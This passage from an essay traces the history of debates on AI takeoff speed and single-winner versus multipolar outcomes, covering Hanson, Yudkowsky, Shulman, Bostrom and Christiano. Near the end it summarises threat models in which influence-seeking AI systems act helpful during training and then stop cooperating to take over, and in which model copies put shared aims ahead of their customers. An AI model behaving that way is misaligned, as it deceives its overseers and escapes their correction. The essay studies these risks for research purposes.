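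Shulman thought the group with that breakthrough could use its emulations as researchers. It might run millions of copies, and each improvement they made would apply to all of them. Hanson replied that this overlooked opportunity cost. If a firm can run an emulated engineer for $10,000 a year and rent it out for $100,000, then keeping the engineer for its own research costs $100,000 in lost rent. Shulman answered that a firm which alone knew the design would get far more from its research spending than anyone else, so it should improve its emulations for a while before selling the technology and ending its monopoly. In the meantime it could raise money by selling what its emulations produced, such as music and computer games, while keeping the emulations on secure computers. James Miller, another contributor to the exchange, pointed out that a rival without the design could still borrow money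 to develop its own if lenders expected it to succeed.

### Hanson's list of factors

Early in the 2008 debate, Hanson had asked a more general question. If several firms are making the next lawnmower or mobile phone, what determines how far the best product will be ahead of the others? His post *Friendliness Factors* lists fifteen things that matter, including these:

| Widens the gap | Narrows the gap |
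|---|---|
| Competitors start with very different resources | Competitors need inputs from one another |
| Earlier wins make later wins easier | Information leaks to rivals |
| A valuable resource is cheap to seize and defend | Competitors share standards and design features |
| Quality depends on a few crucial design choices | Society acts to stop a few firms winning too much |
| Laws stop rivals from sharing information or inputs | Each competitor can adapt to a different niche |

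When there are more competitors, the best one will usually be further ahead of the average but closer to the second best.

Hanson thought the gap had narrowed over history. The form of life we descend from seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, whereas farming and industry spread much more evenly. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people shared more standards.

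Yudkowsky agreed with all the factors on the list. He focused mostly on the advantage that earlier wins bring and on a factor he added, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what to learn from the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand professionals, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to taking over anything. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's team produced very little of the progress it relied on, whereas an AI that designed its own mind might produce nearly all of its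 own progress. If a group creates 1 percent of the progress it uses, making its own work 50 percent more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5 percent.

### Leaks and trade

Yudkowsky later used countries and species to explain why some leads grow and others shrink. Knowledge spreads between countries, which keeps the most advanced one from pulling steadily further ahead, even if knowledge helps produce more knowledge. When he wrote in 2013, China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by 3 percent, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. Chimpanzees could not import useful genes from our ancestors, so they kept falling further behind.

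In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky expected AI projects to be like separate species, with little exchange between them. Researchers used so many different designs that nobody could buy another system's knowledge and add it to their own. He argued that even two AIs with identical code would form different concepts after seeing the same apple, and would need a common language before they could exchange thoughts about it. If sharing was that hard, each AI's improvements would stay with that AI.

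Hanson answered in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually start in a confusing variety of designs and then settle on a few. Academic visionaries had little reason to make their systems compatible, but commercial developers would have strong reasons to. He also thought intelligence depended mostly on "content", the many small, separate things a mind has learned, and less on architecture, its most basic design. He argued that people who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that can pool such content.

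Hanson also expected trade in physical inputs to hold a leader back. In *Dreams of Autarky*, a 1999 essay he quoted in the debate, he wrote that futurists tend to imagine space colonies, factories and AIs that need almost nothing from others. He thought they were picturing the small, self-sufficient tribes in which humans evolved. A modern firm depends on suppliers worldwide, and they benefit when it does well. Yudkowsky replied that an advanced nanotechnology factory could make its own parts and energy. He also pointed out that computers do most of their calculations locally, even though sending them to specialised machines elsewhere would cost very little. Hanson was unsure that one could infer much about manufacturing from this.

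By 2013, Yudkowsky had conceded that a takeoff spread across many AIs was "not completely unthinkable". He was persuaded by Hanson's argument about standards and by open-source chess programs, which had improved faster because their programmers shared better algorithms. He still expected one winner, mainly because he thought the returns from self-improvement would be so large that the other factors would hardly matter. For example, if a simple trick led to nanotechnology and superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would find it in the same five seconds. An economist writing for Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson on locality, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

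### Sixty doublings

Near the end of the debate, in *What Core Argument?*, Hanson estimated how much an AI would have to grow to take over the world in about a week. He assumed it would need about ten billion times the capacity of one person, because there are roughly ten billion people, and that it would start with far less than one person's. He guessed it would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, "or sixty doublings", though twenty orders of magnitude is closer to 66 doublings. Sixty doublings in a week is one every 2.8 hours, much faster than most AI researchers or growth economists would have predicted.

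Yudkowsky said that an improvement of twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right, except perhaps at the end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He expected programmers to spend some number of years bringing the AI to a critical point. It would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it reached nanotechnology, and by more afterwards.

This correction makes the two men's growth rates look surprisingly close. Two to six orders of magnitude is between 7 and 20 doublings. Yudkowsky had thought a takeoff would probably seem fast to humans, but he wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that his argument would still hold if it took two years. Twenty doublings in two years is one about every five weeks. The slower of Hanson's guesses for an emulation economy, a doubling every month, would give 24 in that time. The comparison is rough, because an AI's capability differs from a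 world's economic output. But Hanson had said a few days earlier that he found it hardest to believe that one project could grow like this while the rest of the world did not.

It also affects another of Hanson's objections. He imagined twenty deep insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness, and calculated that together they would multiply its power by a million. He called this "nowhere near enough" for a takeover. But a million is six orders of magnitude, the top of Yudkowsky's range for reaching nanotechnology. Hanson also doubted whether so many powerful insights exist and whether one team could find them quickly, and these doubts are harder to answer.

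In reply to the two-year remark, Hanson said that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". Expecting a single winner from a two-year takeoff therefore requires assuming that the leader can keep rivals from stealing the design, copying it or attacking throughout that time. In a one-week takeoff, rivals would have almost no time to try.

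### Groups of copies that act as one

Even if many powers survive the takeoff, they might not stay separate. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

A superorganism's main advantage would be that its members accept deletion. An employer could then replace tired workers with fresh copies, much as Bostrom later described. The superorganism might also test a teaching method on a million copies, use the most successful ones as templates and delete the rest. It could test changes to the emulation software in the same way, although most changes would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. An ordinary emulation with a rare skill might copy itself until wages fell to subsistence, but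 a superorganism could make fewer copies and keep the profits, without relying on patents or courts.

Shulman thought some people already had the necessary attitudes. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers believed or leaned towards believing that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want those copies to care about one another. If wages were near subsistence, a small gain in productivity would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers.

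Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other with a surprise attack, although retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's own population. Self-interested individuals would each face a 90 percent chance of death, whereas a superorganism would lose copies it could replace. If its population and hardware then doubled every month, it would regain its original size in a little over three months.

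The same loyalty would make a superorganism good at governing. It could fill an army and a police force with copies whose motives it had tested, replace each one before its values changed, and assign a copy to watch every other resident. Rival superorganisms could enforce treaties through joint inspection teams, resetting the inspectors to saved states after each visit so that they couldn't carry military secrets home. Shulman thought several superorganisms might combine into a singleton in this way.

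Shulman thought this would make a permanent tyranny easier to build, and that it might also end competition before it destroyed everything worth having. But the emulations' values could become quite inhuman while they were still competing, and a singleton that formed afterwards might preserve those values. He therefore recommended choosing and testing the first emulations very carefully.

### Hanson's criticism

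Hanson responded in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, where he observed that evolution and business both produce strong loyalty in small groups and much less in large ones. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a species do, and the members of a team share them more closely than the citizens of a nation. He thought this was because shared values are hard to maintain when different parts of a large system have to adapt to different conditions. Shared values also don't guarantee cooperation, since people who want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly.

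Frequent resetting would also limit specialization. If one copy spends a year learning to repair bridges and another spends it learning to negotiate contracts, they may have no way to combine what they know. If the group keeps only one version, it has to choose an emulation that is fairly good at both tasks but may be worse at each than a specialist.

Hanson also thought that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman described. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware, and it would not need to be devoted to a group to accept that bargain. A society of emulations would need property law anyway, to stop one family of copies from stealing or enslaving another, and applying the same law within a family would cost little more.

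He conceded that training costs would probably lead to large groups of workers copied from the same person, and that these workers would find it somewhat easier to cooperate. But he saw no reason why such groups should grow until one covered a whole civilization.

This criticism seems right about ordinary business, where courts can enforce a contract between strangers. It is less convincing about war, because no court can enforce an agreement between two powers that can destroy each other. But Shulman's example begins with a superorganism that already populates one of those powers, and Hanson questions how it would reach that point.

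### A singleton after the transition

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that even if the arrival of machine intelligence left power divided, a singleton might still form later, continuing a long trend towards larger political units. For example, emulations might come first and then build a more capable kind of AI whose takeoff gave one group a decisive lead. He also thought that a superorganism, an organisation of loyal copies, might become far larger than any present firm or state. Organisations stop growing partly because managers cannot fully monitor or trust their staff, and a superorganism would have much less of this problem.

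A takeoff among emulations would not necessarily be easier to win than an earlier one, because the leading project's rivals would have faster researchers too. In Yudkowsky's example, the leader's uploads thought ten thousand times faster than people, so they could do a year's thinking in fifty minutes. A rival with equally fast uploads could do the same.

### Gaps between developers in 2026

In late 2026 several companies, mostly American and Chinese, are competing to build the strongest general-purpose AI, and none has left all the others far behind. Hanson's list explains part of this. Most leading models are based on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Developers can also train one model on another's answers, even when the two have different designs, which is close to the trade in learned content that Yudkowsky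 thought would be very difficult. Many developers also buy chips from the same suppliers, so a better chip helps several of them at once.

But some of the conditions that worried Yudkowsky are also present. AI systems now do much of the programming, and some of the research, that goes into their successors, so a developer with a better model has better help building the next one. Companies also keep many of their methods secret, and a comparison of released models can leave out a system that a company uses only internally.

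Even an accurate measure of today's gap would not show how large the gap will be later. Suppose AI capability doubles every D months and one company leads by L months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

If capability doubles every year, a project with a three-month lead is only 1.19 times as capable as its followers. If research speeds up until capability doubles every month and the lead is still three months, the leader is 8 times as capable. If capability doubles every week, the leader is about 8,000 times as capable. But if AI helps the followers as much as it helps the leader, the lead should shrink too. Research fast enough to cut the doubling time from a year to a month would also cut a three-month lead to about a week, and the leader would still be 1.19 times as capable.

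A decisive lead could still emerge if research speeds up but the things that hold followers back do not. A company can copy a published idea in days, but building a data centre takes much longer, and so may stealing a well-guarded secret. Yudkowsky suggested in 2013 that policy might decide whether one project or many came out ahead. He had in mind giving a well-intentioned project enough money and talent to win. Forethought recommends almost the opposite, spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties.

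The number of companies may also be a poor guide to the late route. A single company can run many copies of the same model, which start with the same dispositions and usually last only as long as a task. They resemble Shulman's short-lived workers, except that they serve competing customers. If these copies came to put shared aims ahead of their customers' instructions, a market with thousands of rival firms could contain only a handful of independent powers.

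## Why did the slow scenarios get so little attention?

Writers on AI risk spent far more pages on whether one project would win than on what would happen if none did. In the paperback edition of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's chapter on multipolar outcomes takes up 32 of the 320 pages of main text, while he spent 93 on how to control a superintelligent machine or give it good values. The last ten pages of the multipolar chapter are about how a singleton might still form later, which leaves 22 for a world that stays divided. The two passages closest to his 2004 paper, on unconscious outsourcers and on why evolution need not lead upwards, fill six pages.

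Grace's reading group on the book lasted 29 weeks and spent three of them on the multipolar chapter, including one on the late singleton. These proportions almost match the book's, but only because the group read about half a chapter a week. In her notes to *Superintelligence 17*, Grace doubted that Bostrom's brief treatment of multipolar outcomes reflected wider agreement that a singleton was more likely or more important. Her main evidence was Hanson, and she warned readers that the week would be "fairly Robin Hanson themed". Opinion was probably more divided than the book suggests, but much of the material on the other side came from one economist, Hanson.

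*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* gives little room to the competitive future, even though Hanson was one of its two main authors. Of the 714 pages before the bibliography, about 20, in four short posts, are mainly about how people or emulations would live and die in a crowded digital economy, or whether they would respect each other's property. Another 19 pages cover how an emulation economy might begin. Most of the rest concerns how fast AI would improve and whether the improvement would stay in one place.

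*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) is the best guide to the wider literature. It is a survey that cites more than 300 works, and Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote it before *Superintelligence* came out. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that performs at or above the human level in many different domains. They mention that such machines might outcompete people for jobs, but set this aside to concentrate on machines that act in ways their creators did not intend.

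The survey gives two arguments that AGI could be catastrophic. In the slow one, people come to rely on machines for more and more decisions, until it would be very difficult to replace the machines even if they stopped being obedient. The other is that AGIs might suddenly become much more numerous or intelligent, and three subsections explain how. This part of the survey has only one sentence on selection among rival machines. According to that sentence, a gradual takeoff could be "just as bad" as a sudden one, because the AGIs least burdened with goals such as respecting human values would prevail.

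Sotala had predicted in 2012 that this kind of selection would destroy human nature, so the single sentence probably doesn't mean that he had overlooked the idea or thought it silly. A survey of proposals can only review what people have proposed, and there were few proposals for dealing with selection.

The opening sections of Yudkowsky's chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* are about the mistakes people make when they imagine minds unlike their own, and do not mention competition among AIs. The catastrophe they describe is an accident in which researchers build a program without understanding why it works, and wrongly believe that it will be friendly. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of "no existing major works to cite" on the global catastrophic risks of AI. Bostrom's paper on the mindless outsourcers had come out two years earlier, and Yudkowsky thanked Bostrom, among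 others, for comments. Yudkowsky apparently did not count the paper as a major work on AI risk, perhaps because Bostrom had presented it as a paper about evolution.

The Singularity Institute also defined its purpose narrowly. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues said the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion, the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 term for machines that repeatedly make themselves smarter. Shulman co-wrote the paper, although he also worked out how competition might turn groups of emulations into superorganisms.

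The slow scenarios were prominent mainly on blogs. Hanson wrote about the emulation economy on *Overcoming Bias* for years, and Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*, one of his best-known essays, appeared in the same summer as *Superintelligence*. Most people who set priorities for AI risk research read these blogs or wrote for them, so ignorance does not explain the neglect well.

### A sample of opinion from 2012

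An online discussion from the time shows how some readers treated competition among AIs. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, and Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who thought the institute exaggerated, debated the dangers of AI over about two months. They agreed that AGI would probably arrive this century, that it would transform the world after either a slow or a sudden takeoff, and that it might be an existential risk.

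They disagreed about what Goertzel called the "Scary Idea", that a superhuman AI built without an explicit theory of friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity. One argument for it, from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, was that AIs with almost any goal would try to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. Goertzel answered that they need not do so unless many separate AIs were fighting over the same resources, and his intuition was that this would not happen. So although he was a critic of the institute, he did not expect a competitive future either.

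Most of the comments below the dialogue are about rationality, Goertzel's belief in extrasensory perception, and whether a highly intelligent machine could have a stupid goal. Competition comes up in a few places. One reader accepted that competition would eliminate AIs without Omohundro's drives, but thought any AI able to reason about its goals would adopt those drives anyway, so "no evolutionary filter is necessary".

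Other readers discussed whether a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would lose to machines whose only goal was to copy themselves. One thought it would, and added that the copiers would be no better for humanity. Another replied that the paperclip machine could copy itself just as fast until it had won, then make paperclips. Shulman made a similar argument about patient colonists, also in 2012.

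The fullest discussion began when a reader wrote that evolution leads to moral progress, so superintelligences would probably be "super-moral". Other readers voted the comment down. Shulman replied that being good at cooperating does not determine what agents do with their spare resources, which he called slack. Genghis Khan's soldiers were loyal to one another, and this helped them kill millions of people. According to one story, self-interest restrained Khan a little, though it did not make him kind. He wanted to turn conquered farmland into grassland until someone pointed out that living farmers could pay tribute again.

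Shulman then listed three reasons to worry about how machines would use their slack:

- Greg Cochran, another writer on evolution, argued that caring about animals or distant strangers is less competitive than caring only about useful partners. Kindness to animals may reassure potential allies, but machines could do this more cheaply by building reputations or opening their source code.
- Hanson thought that much of modern moral progress was a return to the ideals of foragers, which wealth had made affordable. He expected it to collapse once machines multiplied and became poor.
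- Yudkowsky expected the AIs that were easiest to build to use distant resources for factories and for protecting themselves, whereas a human civilisation would use many of them to create happy beings.

Cochran's and Hanson's arguments are about competition, and Yudkowsky's is about design. Shulman presented all three as answers to the same optimistic claim, without treating the first two as a separate subject or as less serious. But his comment was deep in a long thread, under a remark that readers had voted down. The reader who made that remark was not persuaded. He expected large governments to set whatever level of competition they wanted, and companies to sell only machines that respected their owners.

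One thread on one website is a small sample, and its readers had chosen to read about the Singularity Institute. Still, the thread suggests that people in this circle knew the selection arguments and sometimes took them seriously, but spent little time on them.

### A sudden takeoff seemed likelier, or at least earlier

This is the best-supported explanation for the neglect, because some participants gave it themselves. In December 2008, Yudkowsky estimated how many sequential operations an AI would need to take off. He thought the number would probably be below 10^15 or above 10^19, because the range between them is narrow on a scale that runs from the shortest physical events to the age of the universe. On the processors of the time, this meant less than a week or more than a century. If one AI took more than a century, a faster one would overtake it.

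Yudkowsky rightly called this "a pretty naive version" of his argument. Most large things people build take between a week and a century, because the builders are human and want to see the result. His estimate applies only if the AI does nearly all the work. But anyone who accepted the estimate would have had little reason to study a competitive process lasting decades, because something faster would almost always interrupt it.

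A person could also give priority to a sudden takeoff without thinking it likely. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Yudkowsky's view that it would be the worst case, because it leaves the least time to prepare or correct errors, and that the cautious assumption is to presume the worst. Someone who put the chance of a sudden takeoff at 20 percent could sensibly work on it first, even though they thought it a quarter as likely as gradual development. Only work done beforehand would help in a sudden takeoff, while gradual development would give people years to watch the competition and respond.

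This reasoning fails if a slow catastrophe also has to be stopped before it begins, as Bostrom suspected. Sotala and Yampolskiy wanted a solution, or a combination of solutions, that would work for both cases, and did not accept that either should take priority.

Some people expected a single winner for reasons that had little to do with speed. A participant in Grace's discussion thought a multipolar outcome was unlikely unless somebody aimed for it, because governments would use the first superintelligence for military purposes, including stopping anyone else from building one. Another participant replied that if machines improved gradually, there might be no government far enough ahead to do this.

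But people who doubted a sudden takeoff did not generally turn to the slow scenarios. Hanson rejected Yudkowsky's takeoff and was not alarmed by what he expected instead. Goertzel was open to a slow takeoff but doubted that many AIs would compete. A writer for Econlib (2016) thought Hanson had won the debate and gave this as one reason for rejecting one of Yudkowsky's warnings. The expectation of a sudden takeoff explains the priorities of Yudkowsky and his colleagues quite well, but not why so few of their critics took up the subject.

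### A good singleton would solve both problems

Anyone who thinks a well-designed singleton could end harmful competition has a reason to work on the design and leave the competition for the singleton to deal with. This explanation is nearly as well supported as the first. Bostrom had concluded by 2004 that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. In a December 2008 list of his positions, Yudkowsky described the outcome he expected by default and the outcome he wanted, and a single AI determines the future in both. He titled another post in the debate *Singletons Rule OK*. He imagined a good superintelligence giving the world better rules, then withdrawing and eventually disappearing.

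Goertzel disagreed with the institute about a lot, but he proposed something similar. His "AI Nanny" would be a global system, significantly more intelligent than people, that would delay more radical changes until humanity understood them better. Muehlhauser thought the idea deserved several papers.

Work on safe AI also led towards a singleton for a practical reason. Sotala and Yampolskiy called it a "frequently forgotten point" that making some AGIs safe is not enough, because a careless laboratory could still build a dangerous one. A complete proposal needs some way to ensure that nearly all AGIs are safe, or to stop the others from doing much harm. A power that could do that worldwide could probably limit economic competition as well.

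These texts show that several writers believed in the cure. It is harder to show that this belief decided what they worked on, because none of them wrote that they were leaving competition aside for this reason. Yudkowsky and colleagues mentioned only the intelligence explosion when they stated the institute's aim. If the institute had also expected to rescue humanity from evolution, it might have said so.

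Bostrom does not fit this explanation easily. He believed more explicitly than anybody that a singleton could prevent competitive catastrophes, but he also wrote more about those catastrophes than anybody except Hanson. He warned that a singleton might become a permanent tyranny, which gave him good reason to look for other ways of limiting competition, and he considered some before rejecting them.

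### The leading expert was not alarmed

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey shows how Hanson's attitude may have mattered. They cite his growth model as evidence that AGI could make the economy double in months instead of years, but report that he doubted this would be a major risk to humanity and saw it mainly as a transition like the Industrial Revolution. Hanson therefore appears as a sceptic in a review of catastrophic risks, although he had described the competitive future in more detail than any other author.

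Bostrom's position, that the economy itself could be the catastrophe, had no advocate on the blogs comparable to Yudkowsky or Hanson until Alexander took it up. Until then, a reader could easily conclude that there were only two positions, Yudkowsky's alarm about a takeover and Hanson's calm about a competitive economy.

Hanson also made the problem seem less specific to AI. In a later essay, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, he doubts that human values would stay the same even without AI. If he is right, an AI researcher could reasonably regard the erosion of values as a general problem of history and leave it to somebody else.

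Hanson's calm probably had more effect on how many ideas there were for preventing these scenarios than on how much other writers worried. He was the person best equipped to propose ways of preventing a crowded emulation economy, but he spent his time working out what it would be like, which left later surveys with less to report. Nobody in these texts says that they stopped worrying because he was calm. Yudkowsky and Shulman disagreed with him about many things, and their worry did not depend on his. In the 2012 thread, Shulman used Hanson's own prediction that modern morality would collapse as a reason for concern.

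### Misaligned AI offered better problems

Researchers may prefer a danger that gives them something technical to do. A person worried about an AI with the wrong goals can try to design one that learns what people value. Sotala and Yampolskiy called this approach value learning and considered it one of the two most promising in the long term, along with AI modelled on the human mind. They thought value learning alone might need AI researchers, economists, mathematicians and philosophers. Someone worried about selection among billions of agents has to think about problems of taxation, treaties and property law, which no laboratory can solve by itself.

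If a conclusion seems obvious and nobody can do much about it, people may accept it and move on to something else. A remark from Grace's reading group fits this explanation. Grace asked whether human wages would fall below subsistence in the long run without a singleton or some other powerful force. One participant answered that, in the limit, the evolutionary arguments "seem clear enough", but added, "That isn't very interesting, though". The participant wanted to know how soon it would happen and had little evidence about that. Another replied that what happens in the limit matters more than when.

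Nobody said they had chosen their subject because it was more technical, so this explanation is mostly an inference from how they spent their time. Their subject was also less technical than the explanation implies. In March 2012, Muehlhauser admitted that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Singularity Institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. Hanson had published equations for wages in an economy of machines and for the spread of colonists through space long before then, so the mathematics of competition was, if anything, more developed.

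The slow scenarios also raised plenty of research questions. *Superintelligence 17* ends with seven suggested projects, including working out whether one superintelligence is more likely than many, finding out whether brain emulation is likely to come first, and looking for good ways to avoid a Malthusian outcome. Most of these projects call for an economist or a forecaster, but the people most worried about AI wanted to know how to design a mind.

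Another, simpler reason may have been lack of time. Muehlhauser said that he and Nick Beckstead, another researcher, badly wanted to write formal papers on the institute's main positions "if we can find the time". The institute was unlikely to write much about a danger it considered secondary when it had not found time to write down its central argument.

### The stories depended on brain emulation

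Hanson's economy consists of emulations, and Bostrom's mindless outsourcers begin as uploads, so readers who expected engineers to build AI from scratch before anyone could scan a brain might have set both scenarios aside. At least one participant in Grace's discussion connected the competitive future with the order of inventions. They described emulation as the start of "the standard Hansonian scenario" and thought it would probably come first only if designing AI from scratch proved difficult.

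The arguments don't require emulation. In Hanson's growth model, wages can collapse as soon as machines of any kind substitute for people, and Bostrom thought the loss of consciousness was a clearer danger with AI built from scratch. Sotala and Yampolskiy's sentence about selection refers to AGIs in general. Their account of automation begins with vending machines, programs that find legal documents and virtual assistants for customer service, none of which involves copying a brain.

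Doubts about emulation can't explain Bostrom's choices in *Superintelligence* either. He took brain emulation seriously enough to give it an eight-page section as a route to machine intelligence, and later to discuss whether researchers should promote it, but he still spent most of the book on a single AI. The association with emulation may have put off readers who knew only the stories. It is less likely to have misled specialists, who could see that the same reasoning applied to other machines. This explanation therefore has weaker support than the four before it.

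### A villain makes a better story

The least convincing explanation, at least for the specialists, comes from Hanson's December 2008 post *The Bad Guy Bias*. Most of it is a quotation from a *Washington Post* article by Shankar Vedantam about how people judge tragedies. Psychological experiments have found that a disaster seems worse when a person caused it than when nature, disease or indifference did. People also think that victims deserve more compensation if somebody harmed them by acting rather than by doing nothing. Vedantam compared nations to television detectives, who spend nearly all their time on murder victims and very little on people who die in car accidents or from smoking.

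Hanson added that this bias should also make us worry more about "evil alien intent than unintentional catastrophe". This is easy to apply to the slow scenarios, because nobody in the outsourcing story does anything wrong, whereas a story about a machine that kills everyone has a culprit.

But Hanson did not mention competition in the post, and Yudkowsky thought the bias worked against his own side. He replied that people repeatedly asked him about terrorists building an AI, instead of trying to understand how well-intentioned projects go wrong by default. Two days later he wrote that "the story isn't about good versus evil". The AI he feared would destroy people without hating them, because it had another use for their atoms. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both described disasters that nobody intended, so a preference for villains does not explain why people who understood both kinds of disaster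 paid so much more attention to one.

A milder version of this explanation could still be true. People find agents easy to imagine, and a single AI is an agent even if it is not a villain. In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky described an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places and attend to many things at once, but when they retold stories about God saving people from drowning, they described him as in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group made the same kind of mistake, though significantly less, with stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth.

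An economy has no character for readers to picture. Alexander gave them one by naming the process after a god, which may have helped his essay reach readers whom Bostrom's paper had not. But this is only one case, and the essay is also much livelier than the paper in other ways, which could also explain its reach.

Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) takes the psychological explanation further. It compares fear of AI to the fear of hostile outsiders, and points to dangerous aliens and ghosts as evidence that people extend this fear to minds that aren't human. This might help explain why the public found robots frightening, but it is a later reader's theory about fear of AI in general, so it isn't evidence about how Bostrom or Yudkowsky divided up their work.

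When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Bad Guy Bias*, reposted Hanson's piece for discussion, one reader defended the bias, arguing that a commitment to revenge can deter a criminal, whereas "there's no point getting revenge on nature". Another replied that criminals adapt to whatever people do to stop them. The same effort might therefore achieve more against a threat that cannot respond.

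Economic competition falls partly on each side of that argument. Nobody can take revenge on it, but the firms and uploads involved respond to what others do. A tax on outsourcing would lead some of them to stop outsourcing and others to look for a country without the tax.

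## Did the slow scenarios gain ground when belief in a sudden takeoff weakened?

If the slow scenarios were marginal because people expected a sudden takeoff, those scenarios should have spread when that expectation weakened. It weakened among AI safety researchers in the late 2010s, so the years since then provide a rough test.

### Takeoff speeds after 2018

Christiano, who had earlier predicted that selection would favour patience, wrote the essay that did most to change the argument. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. Somebody would therefore probably build a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI first, and that version would already change the world a great deal. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling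 in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent now.

Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. On Bostrom's scale this would be a moderate takeoff, not a slow one. So a person could stop believing in a sudden takeoff and still expect the whole change to happen within about four years.

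Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and he debated the question with Christiano in 2021. Alexander summarised the exchange in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. One of Yudkowsky's points was that progress can look smooth on the right graph and still feel sudden. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes everything in society.

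They also disagreed about whether human evolution suggests that AI will advance suddenly. Our ancestors took about 7 million years to get from something like a chimp to modern humans, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. If AI research, which began in the 1950s, followed the same proportions, the equivalent step would take about a year. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimps for science or technology, so it could leave large and easy improvements unused, whereas AI companies would not because they select for usefulness.

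Belief in a fast takeoff had weakened but not disappeared. Christiano still thought there was about a one in three chance of one. In a later comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, someone who appears to be Christiano raised the estimate from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, found that *Superintelligence* needs a sudden jump in capability to conclude that catastrophe is likely. Without one, a single AI would struggle to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and people could correct badly designed systems by trial and error. Christiano and Grace had dropped the assumption of a jump but still saw misaligned AI as the danger. Other writers worried about misuse, about war between great powers, or about "value erosion from competition".

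Bostrom's old subject was therefore back on the list by 2019, but near the bottom. Adamczewski thought all the newer arguments were less detailed than the early ones, and that the dangers unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale. Another post, *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), counts at least six separate arguments. It considers whether the apparent shift was only a change of emphasis, because readers had misinterpreted the original authors or those authors had overemphasised some of their beliefs. That is at least partly true of Bostrom, who had published both kinds of story.

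### What failure looks like

Thirteen months after his essay on takeoff, Christiano published *What failure looks like*. He began by rejecting the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, then told two stories.

In one scenario, machine learning makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. A police force can reduce the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by suppressing reports, and a system trained to lower that number will find both methods. An investor who wants to improve the world may end up with advisers who are good at persuading investors that they have improved it. People notice these failures and fix them for a while, until the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning and need trial and error of their own. The states that try to stop fall behind economically and militarily.

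This resembles Bostrom's argument that selection would reappear among states, except that the winners in his scenarios multiply. Here selection happens in training and management and favours whatever raises the score, without anyone having to multiply or become poor. Christiano called the result "going out with a whimper". Bostrom had used the word "whimper" in 2002, although both men could have taken it from T. S. Eliot.

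The other story is about AI systems that seek influence. Such a system has good reason to perform well in training, so training may not distinguish it from one that wants to help. Tests of whether a system seems nice reward it for appearing so. These systems remain useful until society could no longer recover if many of them failed together, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, and then they stop cooperating. This is a takeover by many AIs instead of one. It builds up gradually but ends abruptly, so only the story about measurement is fully a slow scenario.

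*What failure looks like* also contains the best direct evidence that views on takeoff mattered. Christiano wrote that if takeoff were fast enough, he would expect something more like the stereotypical AI catastrophe, because companies would be less likely to deploy AI widely beforehand and the basic problems would occur inside one laboratory. At least for him, the idea of a failure spread across society depended on the expectation that society would have AI for some years first.

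### A survey of researchers in 2020

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 135 people who worked at leading organisations in AI safety and governance or independently. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was that each of several scenarios was the one that had occurred. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports the answers of the 75 researchers who responded.

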